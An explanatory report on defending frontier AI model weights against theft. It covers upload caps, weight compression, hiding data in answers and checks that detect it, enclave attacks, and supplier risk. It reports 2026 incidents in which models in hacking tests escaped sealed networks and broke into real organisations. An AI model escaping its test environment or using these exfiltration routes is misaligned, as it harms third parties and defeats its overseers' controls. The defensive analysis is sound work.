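The cap has to apply to all copies of the weights combined. If ten data centres hold the same model and each can send out 4 kilobytes a second, a thief who has broken into all ten could take a tenth of the file from each and finish in about five weeks.

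A research cluster can work under a tight cap on outgoing data. Four kilobytes a second adds up to about 350 megabytes a day, enough for a hundred researchers to each take out more than 3 megabytes of text and charts. A popular chatbot needs far more. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) assume in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* that an average user receives ten pages of text a day. For 100 million users, that comes to 3 terabytes a day, or about 35 megabytes a second. If the cap allowed that much traffic, a thief who took over the whole connection could send out the compressed model in an hour.

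Media other than text make the problem worse. By the same estimates, a user who also gets an image, half an hour of speech and half an hour of video each day receives over 38,000 times as much data as one who gets only text. Brown and colleagues suggest physically separating the servers that hold the language model from those that produce other media, so that the language model's servers can have a tight limit on outgoing data.

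### Sending customers less data

*Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a February 2024 essay from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposes a way to serve customers under a tighter cap. The lab trains a weaker model, whose theft it could tolerate, to imitate its strong model. It keeps the strong model in an inner data centre and puts copies of the weaker one in both that centre and an outer one. When the strong model answers a question, the inner centre sends very little data for the words that the weaker model would have predicted. The outer centre uses its copy of the weaker model to reconstruct the full answer and sends it to the customer.

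The essay also proposes housing researchers next to the cluster, in an intermediate zone with its own upload limit, because much of their data never needs to leave the site. The building would have one entrance, and guards would search everyone leaving. Several independent devices would count the outgoing data, and some would use different hardware in case one type had a hidden backdoor. The cable would be too slow to carry the weights out quickly.

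The essay, whose author disclaimed any expertise in security, gave such a scheme about a 25 percent chance of cheaply stopping every thief who stayed outside the building, and about a 60 percent chance of at least being a useful extra defence. Its prospects depended largely on how much text a lab's best model would produce over its lifetime compared with the size of its weights. A service with 100 million users would produce more than 2 terabytes of text, the size of a large model's weights in this example, within a day, so the scheme looks more promising for models with few customers.

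*Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) measured how far labs can shrink this text. A language model adapted to the topic of each conversation compressed real chatbot exchanges to about 9 percent of their size, compared with 18 percent without adaptation and 77 percent for gzip, a common compression program. Such compression helps, but probably not enough for a popular service. Even if a lab cut its outgoing text 20-fold, from 3 terabytes a day to 150 gigabytes, the full connection could still carry the compressed model in 20 hours.

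The paper also tested a much more extreme method. Haiku, a small Anthropic model, attempts a problem and then asks Opus, a larger one, ten yes-or-no questions about its attempt. Opus sends back only ten bits, so a thief would need 100 billion such replies to extract 125 gigabytes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, Haiku fixed 7.9 percent of the problems that it had got wrong and Opus could solve. It fixed 6.5 percent when it answered its own questions, so most of the improvement seems to come from making Haiku check its work. Customers who pay for a strong model would get little of its ability this way.

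### How far a thief can compress the weights

The factor of 16 comes from Brown and colleagues. Labs already compress models to run them more cheaply, but only about fourfold, because the models have to stay fast. A thief can compress further by accepting a file that is useless at first and repairing the model after the theft. Brown and colleagues measured compression against weights stored at 16 bits, or two bytes, each. If a lab already stores its weights at four bits each, compressing them to one bit each makes the file only four times smaller.

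Brown and colleagues got their best result with a model of 1.5 billion weights. They compressed it from 16 bits per weight to 1.15, then retrained it on a billion tokens, roughly 0.01 percent of the text used to train the original. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 56.5 to 54.9 percent. They call this 16-fold compression, although the figures work out closer to 14-fold. At 0.58 bits per weight, or about 28-fold compression, the score fell to 48.4 percent.

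A model with 7 billion weights lost much more. Its score fell from 70.5 to 48.5 percent at about tenfold compression, and by five points at about fivefold. It received only a twentieth as much retraining as the smaller model, so this does not show that larger models are harder to compress. Brown and colleagues suspect that larger models are easier to compress, because the weights of a 70-billion-weight model changed very little under 160-fold compression, but they did not test whether the compressed model still worked. Frontier models are larger still. A lab planning its defences can sensibly assume that a thief could compress the weights by a factor of 16, but nobody has shown that this is possible without badly damaging a frontier model.

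The study estimates the effect on a theft of a model with 1.8 trillion weights. The thief has 200,000 fake customer accounts and can hide pieces of the model in a tenth of the data in each answer. With text alone, the theft takes 6,000 days, or about 188 days if the thief compresses the weights 32-fold. If the lab has a 0.1 percent chance of noticing the theft each day, compression raises the thief's chance of finishing undetected from about 0.2 percent to 83 percent. Adding one image per user per day shortens the compressed theft to under four days.

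These figures show how much compression matters, but they rest on guesses. The chance of detection is invented and is assumed to stay the same however much data the thief sends. The figures also use a compression factor of 32, but the small test model lost eight points at a lower factor.

Brown and colleagues tested three defences. One was extra training that makes the weights harder to compress, which raised the thief's costs by only 3 to 10 percent. Another regularly rearranges the weights without changing the model's behaviour, so that pieces stolen on different days do not fit together. A thief can largely undo this with standard mathematics. The researchers recovered a working layer of a model with little extra training, though recovering a complete model seemed much harder.

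The third defence, which they found the most promising, hides a mark in each copy of the weights that records where and when the lab installed it. Adding the mark to one layer took a tenth of a second, and the mark survived ordinary retraining. They did not test whether a thief could deliberately remove it. The mark does not prevent theft. It helps investigators only if they obtain the stolen file, and a state that keeps the model for its own use would not hand it over.

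### Checking answers for hidden data

An attacker who controls the server can hide data in ordinary answers. Several words often fit equally well in a sentence, and the attacker can use the choice between them as a code. The text looks normal to a customer, but an accomplice with an account can decode the message. Filters that look for strange text are unlikely to detect it.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) proposes checking a model's answers for hidden data by generating them again on a trusted second server. Language models choose words partly at random, but a starting value called a seed determines the random numbers, so a server with the same model, question and seed should choose almost exactly the same words. Small rounding differences between chips still cause a few mismatches, and an attacker can hide data only where a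 mismatch could plausibly be a rounding error.

On a model with 30 billion weights, the check reduced the data an attacker could hide to less than 0.5 percent of the traffic. At that rate, stealing a 1-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one. But a thief who compressed the file 16-fold would cut 200 days to less than two weeks. The method also depends on keeping the second server secure. If someone has altered the model to reveal its weights, the second server will produce the same answer and the check will pass.

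A patient attacker leaves little evidence in any one answer. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) describes a test that adds up weak evidence over many answers. The chance that it ever raises a false alarm stays below 1 percent, as long as normal traffic behaves as it did during setup. The paper compares the test with an alarm that uses the rules of Rinberg and colleagues and goes off at the first word they class as dangerous. That alarm missed every attack by someone who did not know the seed, but went off on nearly every series of normal answers.

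The new test typically took 6 to 14 answers to detect attackers who didn't know the seed. Attackers who knew the seed could hide data only where two words were almost tied, which made them slower but harder to catch. With one of the four models, such an attacker sent about 0.03 bits per token and escaped detection for all 250 answers in the test.

That rate is too low to steal a large model. With 200,000 accounts that each receive ten pages a day, a thief would need more than 65 years to send out 125 gigabytes, even if the test never detected the attack. But a 256-bit encryption key would fit in about 8,400 tokens, or 6,300 words, and a thief who has already copied the encrypted weights may need only the key. Egress limits do little to protect such small secrets, so a lab also has to control which machines and people can obtain the key.

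### How confidential computing works

Encryption protects weights in storage and while they move between computers, but a chip normally has to decrypt them to run the model. Methods for computing directly on encrypted data are still too slow for large models. Confidential computing decrypts the weights only inside a protected part of the hardware, called a trusted execution environment or enclave, which even the machine's operating system cannot read.

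Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a design for running models this way. Pattern Labs is the security firm now called Irregular. The process has four main steps:

1. The lab encrypts the weights and puts the encrypted files in ordinary cloud storage. A separate key service holds the key.
2. A server starts a program inside an enclave. The hardware calculates a digital fingerprint of the program and signs it, together with a temporary public key that belongs to the enclave. This signed proof is called an attestation.
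3. The key service checks that the signature comes from genuine hardware and that the fingerprint matches an approved program. It then encrypts the weights' key so that only this enclave can read it, and sends it over.
4. The program decrypts the weights inside the enclave, runs the model and sends out the answers.

If an attacker takes over the server and changes the program to copy the weights to a disk, the program's fingerprint changes and the key service does not release the key. If the attacker leaves the program alone and tries to read its memory, the hardware should block the attempt. But if the approved program has a bug that lets the attacker take control of it with a specially written request, the fingerprint is still correct and the attacker may reach the weights. An attestation proves only which program is running, so somebody still has to make sure the program is safe.

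Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore recommend a small program with as little outside software as possible. The lab and the cloud provider should each be able to read its source code and build it independently with an identical result, which shows that nobody has secretly added anything. The lab also has to withdraw approval from old versions. Otherwise an attacker can start one with a known flaw and still receive the key.

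The enclave must also cover the accelerators, which do most of the calculation. Some, such as Nvidia's H100, have their own protected mode. Others can only be attached to an enclave on the main processor, and the weights then travel unencrypted between the two. Large models run on many accelerators at once, and the design does not address the security of the fast connections between them.

The design protects only a finished model while it answers requests. A lab that trains the model outside an enclave, or keeps an unencrypted backup, gives a thief an easier target. An attacker can also steal the encrypted files and wait for a leaked key or a way to break the encryption.

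According to *AI Security Priorities*, Microsoft is already working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing into commercial use. Demonstrations are still far from a working service. Labs have to manage keys for many machines and investigate incidents without looking inside the enclave. There is also no common standard for checking attestations from different manufacturers.

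### Physical attacks on enclaves

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue University published TEE.fail, an attack on the enclaves of current Intel and AMD processors. For under $1,000, they built a device that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the data passing through (The Hacker News, 2025). The data is encrypted, but repeated patterns in it can reveal its contents. The researchers recovered secret keys from fully updated machines, including some of the keys that sign attestations.

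An attacker with one of these signing keys can make an ordinary machine look like a genuine enclave. In the design above, the key service could then send the key to the weights to an unprotected machine. The researchers also used stolen keys to run AI programs outside an enclave while passing the checks for Nvidia's protected accelerators. Pattern Labs and Anthropic had listed forged attestations as a risk four months earlier.

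AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no fix because its technology is not meant to stop physical attacks. Intel (2025) likewise said that physical attacks remained outside the scope of its protection. Two similar attacks published only weeks earlier, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked on an older type of memory. The DDR5 attack showed that newer memory had not solved the problem.

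A hacker in another country cannot attach this device without help, so enclaves still make remote theft harder. But a bribed technician could attach it, and a state may be able to place someone in a data centre or tamper with a server before delivery. Enclaves therefore need guards, tamper-evident equipment and supervised repairs. When a lab rents its computers, the cloud provider does much of this work.

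### Secure weight modules

*AI Security Priorities* proposes separate hardware for the most sensitive models. A secure weight module would store the weights and do all the calculations inside a single tamper-resistant device. It would have no operating system and no general-purpose commands, so an attacker could not tell it to copy a file. Other computers could send it requests to run the model and perhaps perform a few other approved functions.

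Inside the chip, one area would hold the weights, which the lab could write only once. A second area would hold questions, intermediate results and answers. Fixed circuits between the two would prevent the weights from reaching the second area. A separate monitor would check that the chip performed only permitted operations. If the device detected tampering, it would erase its secrets.

An enclave relies on dozens of components, and a flaw in any one can expose the weights. The module would have far fewer parts to attack, and its designers might prove mathematically that some of its protections work. Banks and other companies already keep encryption keys in simpler devices of this kind. Running a large AI model in one is much harder, because the module needs roughly the power of a full accelerator and has to release the heat without giving an attacker a way in.

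The complete module is probably several years from production. Specialist firms estimate that protection against tampering by states would take 18 months to four years to develop. The module must accept security updates without giving attackers a way in. The proposal's target is a slowdown of less than 10 percent. Because the chip would be built only for running models, it would help little with training or with research that changes the weights.

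Even a perfect module would not stop distillation, because the module has to give answers. Its designers could limit what the answers reveal, for example by withholding the model's reasoning or adding small random changes, but *AI Security Priorities* treats this as an unsolved problem for many uses.

### Insiders and cost

An employee with permission to change a defence may be able to get around it. Someone who can raise the egress limit for an urgent transfer can also raise it to steal the weights, and someone who can carry a drive out of the building can avoid the network altogether. Confidential computing relies on rules about which programs may receive the key, so the people who set those rules need watching. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that anyone who can edit the rules can, in effect, decrypt the weights.

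The choice of key service affects how many people have this power. A service run by the cloud provider is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the lab's administrator account there could approve a new user. A lab can run its own service, but that is difficult to build securely. It can also put the service inside the enclave so that the key never leaves, which is effectively what RAND requires at SL4 and SL5. For especially dangerous models, the lab could keep the key service offline except when a server needs to load the weights. Two-party authorization would also help if it covered changes to the rules as well as requests for the weights.

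Cost may decide how soon labs adopt these measures. *AI Security Priorities* ranks confidential computing fourth and secure weight modules eighth in importance, but neither makes its top ten for cost-effectiveness. An egress limit on a research cluster is probably the cheapest first step, since it needs no new chips and doesn't affect paying customers. Checking answers takes little extra computing power, according to Rinberg and colleagues.

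### What each side has to know

A network engineer can enforce a cap on outgoing data but may not know how much an experiment needs to release. A researcher knows this but may overlook ways around the cap, such as sending a message through the timing of harmless data. If either sets the limit alone, it could block useful work or let a model's weights leave the lab in an afternoon.

The work on hidden data needs the same combination. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues had to measure normal rounding errors separately for each model and the software that ran it. If engineers changed the software without telling the security team, the alarm could go off for no reason or miss a real attack. Keri Warr of Anthropic and researchers from universities and other institutions co-wrote both papers on checking answers, so a lab and outsiders have already worked together closely in this area.

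Hardware protection involves more organisations. Chip makers have to isolate memory and turn off debugging features that could expose the weights. Cloud providers have to restrict their own staff, and outsiders need a way to check this. Amazon, for example, had the security firm NCC Group review its claim that its operators cannot get into customers' protected systems. Security specialists can search the enclave program for flaws, while the lab's engineers make sure it still runs the model fast enough. For secure weight modules, AI researchers may have to change the model's design to suit the hardware.

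These tools could also help rivals who do not trust each other. *AI Security Priorities* suggests that confidential computing lets a company show others that it has adopted strong security, and that secure weight modules could support international agreements. A lab could use an attestation to prove to a competitor or an inspector that only an approved program can read certain weights, without revealing them. But the proof would apply only to the machine that produced it, so an inspector would need another way to check whether the lab kept another copy elsewhere.

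## Outside security firms and contractors as help and as risk

Labs hire outside firms for some of the expertise they need to protect model weights. But a lab does not directly control those firms' employees and computers, so a firm hired to improve security can also weaken it.

### Irregular and its customers

Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, worked with Anthropic on the design for running models inside protected hardware. Dan Lahav, the chief executive, and Omer Nevo, the chief technology officer, founded the firm, according to Globes' *Israeli AI security lab Irregular raises $80m*. CTech, an Israeli technology news site, reports that it was founded in 2023 and has contracts with OpenAI and Anthropic. Meta also uses the firm. Irregular (2025) announced its $80 million in funding in September 2025 and said its annual revenue was in the millions of dollars.

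Lahav, who heads Irregular, a company that sells security services to AI labs, co-wrote RAND's 2024 report and so helped define the levels that outsiders now use to grade those labs. Such overlaps are hard to avoid because few people know both AI and security well, and the report also had other authors and drew on many experts. Still, when a lab asks Irregular how to reach a higher level, the firm may earn money from the answer it gives.

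Wilson Sonsini (2025), the law firm that advised Irregular on the funding, describes two kinds of test. One measures how much a model could help with cyberattacks, and the other measures how well it withstands them. According to Sequoia Capital's *Partnering with Irregular*, OpenAI has cited Irregular's tests in its published safety documents for models including o3 and GPT-5. Anthropic and the British government use SOLVE, Irregular's system for scoring the difficulty of hacking challenges. Irregular also designs defences and writes compliance standards. Sequoia's praise for this work is weak evidence because it has invested in Irregular, but the published documents are easy to check.

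### Which services protect weights

Security firms offer several services, and some of them do nothing to stop a thief.

| Service | What the firm does | Effect on the weights | What the firm needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Attacks the lab's systems with permission and reports how it got in | Finds routes to the weights before a thief does | Permission to attack, but no copy of the weights |
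| Design review | Looks for flaws in a system before the lab builds it | Can close a route while changes are still cheap | Detailed plans, which would also help an attacker |
| Capability testing | Measures what a model can do, such as hacking | None directly, but helps the lab decide how much protection the model needs | Use of the model, often before release and without its usual safeguards |
| Incident response | Investigates a break-in and helps remove the intruder | Limits further loss, but cannot bring back a stolen copy | Broad access to logs and systems at short notice |

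A lab can run a penetration test without risking anything valuable by putting a dummy file where the weights would be. If the testers reach the file, the lab learns that an attacker could reach the real weights the same way.

After its models escaped from a sealed test environment in July 2026, OpenAI hired outsiders for conventional incident response and for a separate assessment of the models' behaviour. According to OpenAI (2026), CrowdStrike, a large security company, helped with the incident response by checking what the models had done inside OpenAI's network and elsewhere, while METR and Redwood Research did the assessment.

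A lab could spend heavily on capability testing without making its weights any harder to steal. Much of the outside work that labs publicise consists of these tests, so a list of security partners doesn't necessarily show that a lab's weights are well protected. Irregular's best-known work is capability testing, and it led to the incidents of 2026.

### One supplier, three labs

Irregular builds simulated computer networks in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information by hacking. The labs switch off the model's usual safeguards for these tests to measure its full ability, so they depend on the network being sealed. In 2026 it turned out that some of these networks had internet access by mistake, although the models had been told in their instructions that there was none. In a small share of runs, models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta broke into the systems of real organisations.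 In one scenario, the invented name of the target company matched a real website.

Anthropic found the problem first. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the escape from its own test environment, Anthropic began searching its records and stopped all its hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that six of the 141,006 test runs searched had led to break-ins at three organisations. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet, as OpenAI (2026) reported on 4 August. Meta disclosed its own case the next day.

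Anthropic's first search missed some records. In August the company found a fourth incident, which had gone unnoticed since January. Anthropic reported in a follow-up that it then searched roughly 481 million records and found no other case as serious.

The tests did not put weights at risk. Anthropic ran its side on separate computers with no access to its sensitive internal systems, and Irregular found no evidence of a breach at any of its customers. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* that Irregular's assurance could mislead readers because it covers the labs but not the organisations that the models broke into.

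The mistake matters for weights because the strongest protections, such as those in the draft SL5 standard, also depend on a sealed network. If nobody checks that a connection is closed, a lab can believe it has this protection when it does not.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* gives several reasons why nobody noticed the break-ins. The firm typically had 48 to 72 hours to deliver results, and the records of a hacking test are full of suspicious activity. Break-ins also happened in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. At that rate, someone who read 1,000 randomly chosen runs from start to finish would have had less than a 10 percent chance of seeing one.

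A short check before each test would have revealed the open connection without anyone having to read the runs. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy called this a matter of "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). Monitoring the network traffic would also have helped. When the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran its own tests that July with internet access deliberately switched on, models again went beyond their limits. The institute's monitoring picked up unusual data transfers three days after the tests began, and staff contained the problem within about an hour, according to OpenAI.

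### What went wrong, and how widely

Irregular attributes the incidents to one evaluation scenario and says they were not materially separate. This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which each of the first three incidents involved a different scenario. Woodward also objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents.

The disagreement affects the remedy. If the main cause was an unlucky company name, Irregular can solve the problem by checking names more carefully before every run, as it plans to do. If it was the open connection, every scenario on the same infrastructure was exposed, whatever its target was called. Anthropic's account supports the second explanation. Irregular seems to have acted on it too, since Semafor's source says the company cut off internet access for all the models it tests.

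Whether labs should share a supplier depends partly on how its mistakes spread. Suppose each testing firm independently has a 5 percent chance of making a serious mistake in a given year, and that a mistake affects all its customers. If three labs use three different firms, the chance that at least one lab is affected is 14 percent, and the chance that all three are is one in 8,000. Sharing one firm lowers the chance that any lab is affected to 5 percent, but a mistake would then affect all three.

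When labs share a security firm, problems are therefore rarer, but each one affects more labs. That may be acceptable when the problem is a test that goes wrong. It is less acceptable when the problem is stolen weights, because a firm that has reviewed the defences of three labs holds notes on the weak points of all three. A spy who breaks into that firm could save months of work on each lab.

A shared supplier can also alert other labs to a problem that one lab finds. OpenAI learned of the problem because Anthropic had searched its own records and told Irregular. If each lab had used a different firm with the same fault, each would have had to discover it alone. This benefit depends on the supplier being willing and legally free to tell one customer what another has found.

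### Contractors with access to models

Besides security firms, data-labelling companies also have access. Their workers write and rate the answers that labs use in training. In April 2026 an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors at such companies had exploited a flaw in a data collection platform, obtained an API key (a code that lets software send requests to a model), and used several models outside their assigned work.

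The route stayed open for several weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. For about two of those weeks it included Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had restricted to selected organisations because of its hacking ability. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it. The contractors took no weights and reached no customer data.

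The key let the contractors use the models but not copy them, so Anthropic could end their access by closing the route. The detection failure is more worrying, because Anthropic responded very quickly once it knew, but it found out from somebody outside the company.

Press reports from the same month describe a similar case, possibly the same one. Members of an online forum reportedly reached Mythos Preview with the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models (SiliconANGLE (2026)). They found the model partly by using details from a data breach at Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta had paused its contracts with Mercor after the breach. If these reports are right, a leak at one supplier made another supplier's access easier to misuse.

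Anthropic's August Risk Report also covers a larger failure on the platforms its contractors use. For eleven months, the filters that block help with biological weapons were off for about 50,000 people. Only the suppliers had vetted these people, and many suppliers could not have screened out even fairly weak attackers. The setting that disabled the filters also disabled their records. Anthropic later searched the stored conversations and found no clearly concerning misuse. Its previous Risk Report, from February, did not treat these platforms as a source of risk.

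### Terms for a safer arrangement

These cases suggest that before an outsider starts work, a lab should first settle how much access the work requires. A firm that tests a model's abilities has to send it requests but does not need its weights. A worker who rates one model's answers does not need a key that gives access to other models. Keys that work for a single model and expire when the job ends would have limited what the contractors could do in April, even with the flaw in the platform.

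After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of its unreleased models, then resumed them under new rules. By default, a test network may connect only to the model, and the tester must keep the key outside that network and verify the isolation before every evaluation. Among other conditions, testers must also state which systems are off limits and watch each run live so they can stop a model that goes beyond those limits. These rules deal with the connection to the internet. A lab could also require its supplier to keep each customer's tests and records on separate systems, so that an intruder who reaches one customer's data does not get everyone's.

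Rules like these are of little use unless someone outside the supplier can check that it follows them. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, asked Anthropic whether anyone had collected the network logs of the test environments and who was responsible for reviewing them. Casar wrote in September that the company's reply had not answered these questions. A contract can name in advance the person who reads the logs and give the lab the right to inspect them without notice.

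Anthropic has accepted outside inspection of its part in the incidents. Its agreement with METR covers records from beyond the period of the incidents and allows employees to share confidential information with the investigators. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, and both sides must agree to any extension. Anthropic says METR can have as long as it needs, but METR would be in a stronger position with a firm right to continue, especially if its findings were embarrassing.

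Suppliers and labs also need deadlines for reporting problems to each other. Anthropic identified the first three incidents on a Friday and notified Irregular and the affected organisations the following Monday. That delay may be reasonable for a test that has already stopped, but it would be too long with an intruder near the weights, who might finish copying a model over the weekend. Irregular wants a framework for sharing evidence, such as test records, to be agreed before anything goes wrong.

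Public reporting is a separate problem because a supplier has reasons to protect its customers. Irregular published its findings only after the relevant labs had commented, and it did not give a total number of incidents. Woodward complained that Irregular's account contained nothing an outside reader could disprove. The firm plans a white paper on best practice, which would be more useful if it included dates and a way for outsiders to check whether the changes have worked.

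Liability may be the hardest contract term to agree on. Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic described the same supplier's mistake in different ways. A Meta spokesperson blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (quoted in Willison, 2026, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*). OpenAI referred to a misconfigured testing environment. Anthropic described a misunderstanding with its partner and said it would approach the repairs as if it alone were responsible. The Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) sent its questions about the Meta case to Meta, including how the company authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

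The labs' contracts with Irregular are not public, so outsiders cannot tell who would pay. A contract can divide the cost between a lab and its supplier, but it does not bind the organisations the models broke into, which never agreed to take part. The Record found no public statement on whether any of those organisations were considering legal action.

Even a supplier's clear promise to pay for stolen weights might be worth little. By RAND's figures, training Google's Gemini Ultra cost more than twice the funding that Irregular announced in 2025. A supplier of that size could not cover the loss of a frontier model, let alone the harm a thief might do with it. Insurance could help cover the loss of the model but probably not the harm. A lab should therefore assume that it will bear most of any loss itself when it decides how much access to give a supplier.

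### The cost of using only employees

A lab that did all the work itself would still face similar mistakes by its own staff. In OpenAI's July incident, the models acted inside the company's own network as well as elsewhere. When Anthropic reviewed its internal tests that summer, it found several misconfigurations that models had made use of, though none had led to a break-in elsewhere. Anthropic also had records of what its models were doing in Irregular's tests but failed to notice for months.

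Anthropic says it uses outside testers because they offer a wider range of scenarios than it could build alone and because their assessments are independent. The second reason is weaker when the lab chooses and pays the tester, who may hesitate to upset a large customer. Outsiders still find things that employees miss, as METR's test of Anthropic's monitoring system showed.

Employees are not necessarily safer than contractors. Linwei Ding, for example, was a Google employee. The contractors who misused Anthropic's models could not have used their key to take the weights. A trusted engineer with standing access endangers the weights more than a tester who can only send requests.

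Labs would lose the most by doing without outsiders in the work that protects weights directly, because the people who designed a system tend to test it against the attacks they had in mind when they built it. Outsiders can do design reviews and penetration tests on the lab's premises, using dummy weights and keeping their notes in the building. This would make the work slower and more expensive but leave much less for a spy to find at the outside firm's office.

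## The Frontier Model Forum and shared warnings about model copying

In July 2026, news of a faulty test network passed from Anthropic to OpenAI through Irregular, the testing firm both labs used. The two labs can also warn each other directly as members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit. The Forum publishes security guidance and runs an agreement under which members can share information about attacks and dangerous flaws. In 2026 members began using the agreement against distillation, which threatened all of them but did not involve their weights.

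### Members and money

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined later. Its executive director, Chris Meserole, put its spending on AI security research and evaluations at more than $10 million in testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). He answers to a board of members' representatives. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission*, members' fees pay for the organisation, and it does not lobby. Since the members control both the money and the board, the Forum is poorly placed to criticise one of them.

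Only companies with frontier models can join the Frontier Model Forum, which defines these as models that outperform everything in wide use for at least a year. According to its *Membership* page, in 2024 the Forum also asked applicants for published safety guidelines, a review process that can delay or stop a release, and three years of financial support. No Chinese developer belongs, and neither does the company behind Grok, one of the leading American models. A warning sent to all six members can therefore miss a lab that needs it.

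### What members may tell each other

In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement that the Forum calls the first of its kind. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* explains that the companies' experts and lawyers had spent about a year defining its scope. Members can share three kinds of information:

- vulnerabilities, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) or ways to corrupt its training data
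- threats, meaning attempts to manipulate a model or gain unauthorised access to it, including who is behind them and how they work
- capabilities of concern, such as signs that a model could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or could act on its own

An attempt to steal weights counts as a threat under this definition, but the theft of a research idea may not, because the definition refers to models. For example, the hacker who read OpenAI's staff discussion forum in 2023 took know-how but never reached a model.

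The third category is the most delicate to share between competitors, because a lab that warns others about a dangerous new ability also reveals how far its research has got. The Foresight Institute's 2018 white paper had raised the concern that such knowledge would make rivals race harder. The agreement is meant to limit this risk by restricting what recipients do with a warning. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, a brief from May 2026, lists nine permitted uses, all related to safety or security.

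The Forum has published little about how its members share warnings. In an early trial, it alerted researchers at other members when Anthropic published several jailbreaks and when OpenAI reported on people misusing its models. A researcher at one company might also find an unpublished flaw, such as a prompt that makes several companies' models explain how to grow a dangerous virus. The company would check that the finding belongs to one of the three categories, remove details about its own products and send the prompt to the responsible teams at the other members. Those teams would try it on their own models and adjust their filters. They may also train their models to refuse similar requests, but they may not use the material to make a model more capable in general.

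Members keep the contents of these exchanges confidential. It is also unclear how soon a company should send a warning or whether recipients learn who sent it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025), part of its ratings of AI companies, described the details of the agreement's implementation and use as unclear.

The Forum wants to keep voluntary warnings separate from the incident reports that laws may require. If warning a rival about a flaw automatically created a duty to tell a regulator, companies would share less with each other. The drawback is that six companies may know about a danger before any government does.

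American banks have exchanged warnings since 1999 through an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC), which now has thousands of members. A bank can report an attack anonymously, and with so many members, nobody can easily guess which bank it was. Within the Forum, each recipient knows that a warning came from one of five other companies, and may be able to tell which one from the technical details.

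The Forum's small size also helps, because it can send a warning straight to the few teams able to act on it, while a large centre sends its members a lot of information they can't use. In September 2026, for example, WaterISAC sent water utilities a government advisory about the distillation of AI models (WaterISAC, *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, 2026). The advisory was of little use to most of them because they have no frontier model to protect.

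### The security guidance against two attackers

The Forum also writes down the security practices its members agree on. Most of the practices in its *Foundational Security Practices* come from ordinary cybersecurity, and they work best together.

An engineer who runs a lab's backup system might want to sell the weights. Under the rule of least privilege, each account gets only the access its job requires, so the engineer can start a backup but cannot read one. The lab encrypts the backups and gives the keys to a different team, which the guidance calls separation of duties. The engineer could ask for a key, but two administrators must release it together. If the engineer still has access from an earlier job, up-to-date permission records should show it, and monitoring software should detect an unusually large copy. The theft can still succeed if the engineer has an accomplice among the administrators,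 or if the administrators approve requests without reading them.

An outside attacker who has an employee's password but not the physical security key might infect the employee's laptop and wait for the employee to log in. Under an approach called zero trust, the lab's systems check the device even when the connection comes from inside the network, and an infected laptop may fail that check. If it passes, the attacker is still in the office part of the network and must pass another check to reach the part that holds the weights.

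Some of the guidance covers intruders who get past these defenses. Penetration testers try the same route in advance, and reviewers separately look for signs that someone is already inside. A lab that has rehearsed its response can cut off the laptop before the attacker gets further.

The guidance recommends encrypting weights in storage and in transit, but it doesn't cover protecting them while a chip is using them, and it doesn't mention egress limits. It also gives no figures, such as how many people may have access to the weights. Two members could follow it and end up with very different security. The Forum describes the guidance as a starting point that may not suit every company, and has planned more detailed briefs.

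### From separate complaints to shared detection

In early 2025, OpenAI began accusing DeepSeek of distilling its models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling Claude. Urwin (2026) writes in *America’s Biggest AI Players Are Teaming Up to Block Chinese Model Theft* that Google reported a rise in distillation attempts at the end of 2025 but named no company.

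The Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* explains that copiers most want a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write out before answering a hard question. This reasoning is valuable for training another model, so developers usually hide the full version from customers. A copier can ask the model to show its reasoning, submit some reasoning for it to correct, or have it grade other answers and explain the grades. A teacher preparing a mathematics lesson might make any of these requests too, so a lab usually has to look for patterns across many requests and accounts to detect copying.

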